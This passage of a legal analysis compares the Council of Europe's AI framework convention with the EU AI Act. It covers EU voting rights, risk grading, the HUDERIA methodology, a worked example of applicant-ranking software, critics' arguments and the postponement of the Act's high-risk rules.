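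The decision did not settle how many votes the EU will have in the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body. The EU wants 27, one for each member state. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so any of them can object. They may well do so, because the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes if all 20 signatory states ratified and received one vote each.

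If the EU fails to get 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that member states join the convention alongside the EU. Article 27 would then matter in practice, since those states would be parties in their own right. For now, each member state may send one representative to the Conference as part of the EU delegation.

This arrangement is probably why Schneider counts all 27 EU countries among the signatories in his slides, although only the EU itself signed. A treaty that the EU concludes binds its member states under EU law, and the EU has declared that the convention will apply wherever the EU treaties apply.

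## How do the convention's principles differ from the Act's risk tiers, and can the Act carry them out?

The EU plans to meet its human rights duties under the convention mainly through the AI Act. That law is built largely on product-safety rules, so it is not obvious that it suits this purpose.

### How the Act works

The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws to support the single market. A few rules, such as those on facial recognition by the police, are based on the EU's separate power over data protection. A company whose system meets the Act's requirements can sell it in every member state, and national governments generally cannot add their own requirements.

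The company's duties depend on what the system is for. In employment, the Act prohibits AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is legal but "high-risk", and has to meet detailed requirements. A chatbot that answers questions about a vacancy must make clear that it is a machine. The Act sets no specific duties for a program that corrects the spelling in a job advertisement.

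An annex to the Act lists most high-risk uses, in areas such as education, employment, policing and migration. The rest are AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A provider can argue that a listed system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as software that ranks applicants does.

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. For hiring software, the provider then checks compliance without an outside inspector and attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, must follow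 the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs.

### How the convention works

The convention contains seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some impose stronger obligations than others. States must "ensure" that adequate transparency requirements are in place, but are only "called upon" to enable controlled environments for testing AI.

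The chapters on remedies and risk are more concrete. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have effective procedural safeguards, as well as the information and complaint procedure listed in Schneider's slides. States must have measures for repeatedly identifying, assessing and reducing risks throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, these measures must include testing before first use and take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake.

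The duty to consider bans is light, since a state can comply by assessing whether a ban is needed and deciding that it is not.

The convention requires measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. The Act has no general counterpart to these duties, but it does regulate particular products in this field. For example, its list of high-risk systems includes software that helps judges interpret the law.

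### Two ways of grading risk

The European Commission describes both the convention and the Act as risk-based, and both set stricter requirements where AI could do more harm. But under the Act, EU legislators judged the risk in advance for whole categories of use, and providers look up where their product belongs. The convention leaves that judgement to each state, which must grade its measures by the severity and probability of harm in a given context.

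Suppose an insurer's software charges people from certain neighbourhoods much more for car insurance. The Act lists life and health insurance pricing as high-risk but not car insurance pricing, so its high-risk requirements do not apply, however unfair the prices are. A state bound only by the convention would have to consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether or not a list covered car insurance, but it could then decide that its existing discrimination law was enough.

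With a fixed list, companies know which rules apply to them before they invest, but the list can miss harms that legislators did not foresee. Case-by-case grading can catch those harms, but two countries may treat the same software differently. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) allows for such differences by leaving each state to balance the competing interests and accepting guidance, industry agreements and existing law as possible measures.

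The two approaches overlap. Under the Act, the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses, and must consider the severity and likelihood of harm when it does. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks of their own products. The convention does not prohibit fixed categories, so a state may use them to decide how strict its measures should be, as the EU has done.

### HUDERIA

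States and organisations can use HUDERIA to assess AI systems case by case. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and the CAI adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the methodology with the first set of supporting materials.

An assessment normally begins with an analysis of the system's context. A team describes what the system is for, what data it uses and whom it may affect, and asks whether AI is a suitable solution in the first place. It then estimates the probability of each possible harm and its severity, which has three components:

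- scale, or how serious the harm would be;
- scope, or how many people it would affect and for how long;
- reversibility, or how far those people could be restored to their earlier situation.

If the risks are insignificant or unlikely, the team can stop there. Otherwise it may consult the people affected, assess the risks in more depth and draw up a plan to reduce them, with remedies where appropriate. It repeats the review as the system and its surroundings change. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024), the announcement of the methodology, gives the example of a hiring system that proves biased against certain groups. The plan might be to adjust the algorithm or introduce human oversight.

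HUDERIA has no formula for combining severity and probability, and no score above which a system counts as dangerous. Teams may use numbers, a risk matrix or their own judgement, and may leave out parts of the method. A state can comply with the convention without using HUDERIA, and using it does not prove compliance.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a program ranks applicants partly by gaps in their employment history, which puts many people with disabilities lower on the list. A public employment office uses it to propose candidates to employers, and a private firm uses it to fill its own vacancies. The table compares the duties each would have in an EU country, once the Act's high-risk rules apply, with those each would have outside the EU under the convention alone.

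| | Employment office in the EU | Private firm in the EU | Country bound only by the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the use is risky? | EU legislators, in advance | EU legislators, in advance | The state |
| What must the software's maker do? | Meet the Act's requirements before selling it | The same | Whatever national law requires |
| Who assesses the effects on rights? | The maker and the office | The maker, but the Act requires no separate rights assessment from the firm | The state chooses, but must have measures for assessing risks |
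| What can a rejected applicant find out? | That the office used the software, and what role it played | The same | Enough to contest the decision, if the state finds the effect on rights significant |
| Where can the applicant complain? | To the authority that supervises the Act | The same | To a competent national authority |

The last two rows of the final column apply in full to the employment office. How far they apply to the private firm depends on how the state has chosen to deal with companies.

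In the EU, the main difference between the two users is that the employment office must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the program. It must work out which groups the program could harm, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The Act requires this of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers, but not of an ordinary employer. The firm would usually have to assess the risks under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and the maker must consider fundamental rights when it designs the program. But the maker may know little about the firm's vacancies or applicants.

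The Act can help a rejected applicant find out what happened, but it does not itself entitle her to compensation. To argue that the ranking discriminated against her because of a disability, she has to rely on national laws that implement the EU's directive on equal treatment at work.

Outside the EU, the state must apply the whole convention to the employment office and to a contractor that runs the program for it. The explanatory report names staff recruitment as a use whose risks states should consider, but it leaves them to decide whether a system affects rights "significantly" and whether it "substantially informed" a decision. A government might conclude that the system did not substantially inform a decision if a caseworker reviewed every ranking.

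The convention's effect on the private firm is much less certain. A state that has made a declaration like Norway's must apply the convention's principles and obligations to the firm. A state that has promised only "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has, must still address the risks, but under the explanatory report those measures can be voluntary. The applicant might then have only the country's ordinary discrimination law to rely on.

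### What "exclusively" means

Under an April 2026 decision by the Council of the EU, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The regulation is the AI Act, and *acquis* means the body of existing EU law, so the Act does not have to implement the convention alone. The other relevant laws listed in the decision cover discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product liability.

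The wording is probably meant to stop member states from writing 27 separate implementing laws, which could undermine the Act's uniform rules. It also means any gap in EU law becomes a gap in how the EU carries out the convention, at least in the fields the EU has harmonised.

In its declaration on companies, the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI of the convention to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI in the Union. Those chapters contain all the principles and the duties on remedies and risk. This promise is much firmer than the convention required. But it may not cover a company that develops hiring software in the EU and sells it only abroad, even though the convention covers a system's whole life from its design onwards.

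The EU also concluded this human rights treaty under Article 114, its internal-market power. The Commission explained that an agreement's legal basis depends on its main purpose and content, and that the convention's purpose and content largely coincide with the Act's. That is a sound argument about EU procedure, but it does not show that market rules are enough to protect the rights the convention covers.

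### The case for relying on the Act

The Commission called the convention and the Act "fully consistent" partly because they share a definition of AI. It also matched the convention's principles with the Act's rules on matters such as data governance, transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. It added that the Act gives people a right to complain, and that the Act's supervisory authorities correspond to the independent oversight bodies the convention requires.

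This comparison is a good argument that a company can obey the Act without causing the EU to breach the convention, but not that the Act covers every duty in the convention. The Commission wrote that the Act's more detailed requirements cover the convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent", and it relied on other laws for the rest, including the Digital Services Act for protecting democratic debate.

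The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. Two members, José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, set out the reasons in the Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), which they prepared for the committees responsible. They regarded the convention as an international baseline that EU law already exceeds. They thought joining would tie the Act to a binding international framework and help the EU persuade other countries to adopt its standards.

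Cepeda and Cunha called the fundamental rights impact assessment a "bridge" between the two texts. That description fits the employment office but not the private firm, to which the EU has also promised to apply the convention's duties on risk.

They also wrote that the convention, unlike the Act, does not explicitly require human oversight. It requires "oversight" without specifying that a human must carry it out. According to the explanatory report, effective safeguards should include human review where AI takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so the two members were right that the Act is clearer.

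### What the critics establish

The legal scholar Silvia De Conca argues that product-safety law cannot put human rights duties into effect. A product-safety authority checks whether a type of product meets the requirements for sale, while a court in a discrimination case decides whether someone wronged a particular person, such as the rejected applicant. Software can meet the requirements for sale and still lead to an unlawful rejection.

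The argument is convincing against the claim that the Act alone can implement the convention. It is weaker against what the EU decided, because discrimination and data protection law give people rights they can enforce in court. The Act is also no longer purely a product-safety law, since it includes the impact assessment and a right to an explanation. The EU's arrangement therefore depends heavily on how well these laws work together, and on whether an applicant can use what she learns under one to prove her case under another.

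In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the analysis of the drafts mentioned earlier, Vladislava Stoyanova criticizes the treaty itself for lacking risk categories and lowering protection. A state may still introduce its own categories and stricter rules. But her criticism helps explain why the Commission found so few conflicts with the Act, because a treaty with fewer requirements is easier to implement through existing laws.

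Marco Almada and Anca Radu, in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), argue that the EU tried to model the convention on the Act, and that spreading the Act's approach abroad could hold back the protection of fundamental rights. The Commission's negotiating directives confirm that it sought a treaty compatible with the Act. But the convention did not adopt the Act's method, and the EU's influence shows mainly in what negotiators left out. A country that wants to copy the Act's product checks or CE marks has to take them from the Act itself.

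### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The rules for hiring software and other uses on the Act's list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July.

The rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

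The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons. The technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national systems for supervising the Act and checking products. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU had only given itself more time.

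The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act, but it also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The convention requires states to consider bans of this kind. The Omnibus also allows employers, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as health records to find and correct bias. This could help the firm in the example discover that its software disadvantages people with disabilities.

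The delay matters most if the convention enters into force soon. If it did so on 1 April 2027, the earliest realistic date now, the EU would be bound for eight months before the rules on hiring software applied. Data protection and discrimination law would protect applicants during that time, but the Act would not yet require employers to oversee the software or tell applicants about it.

This would probably not breach the convention, which lets states rely on existing laws and sets no deadline for particular measures. But the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the Act, and that declaration would have little effect for a while.

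Some of the effects may last longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, until someone changes their design significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have to comply even without such a change, by August 2030. A later start therefore lets companies sell more hiring software to private employers under this exemption.

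The other parties may not examine any of this for some time. Each party must report on its implementation within two years after the convention takes effect for that party, so the EU's first report would be due by April 2029. By then all the high-risk rules should apply, unless the EU postpones them again.
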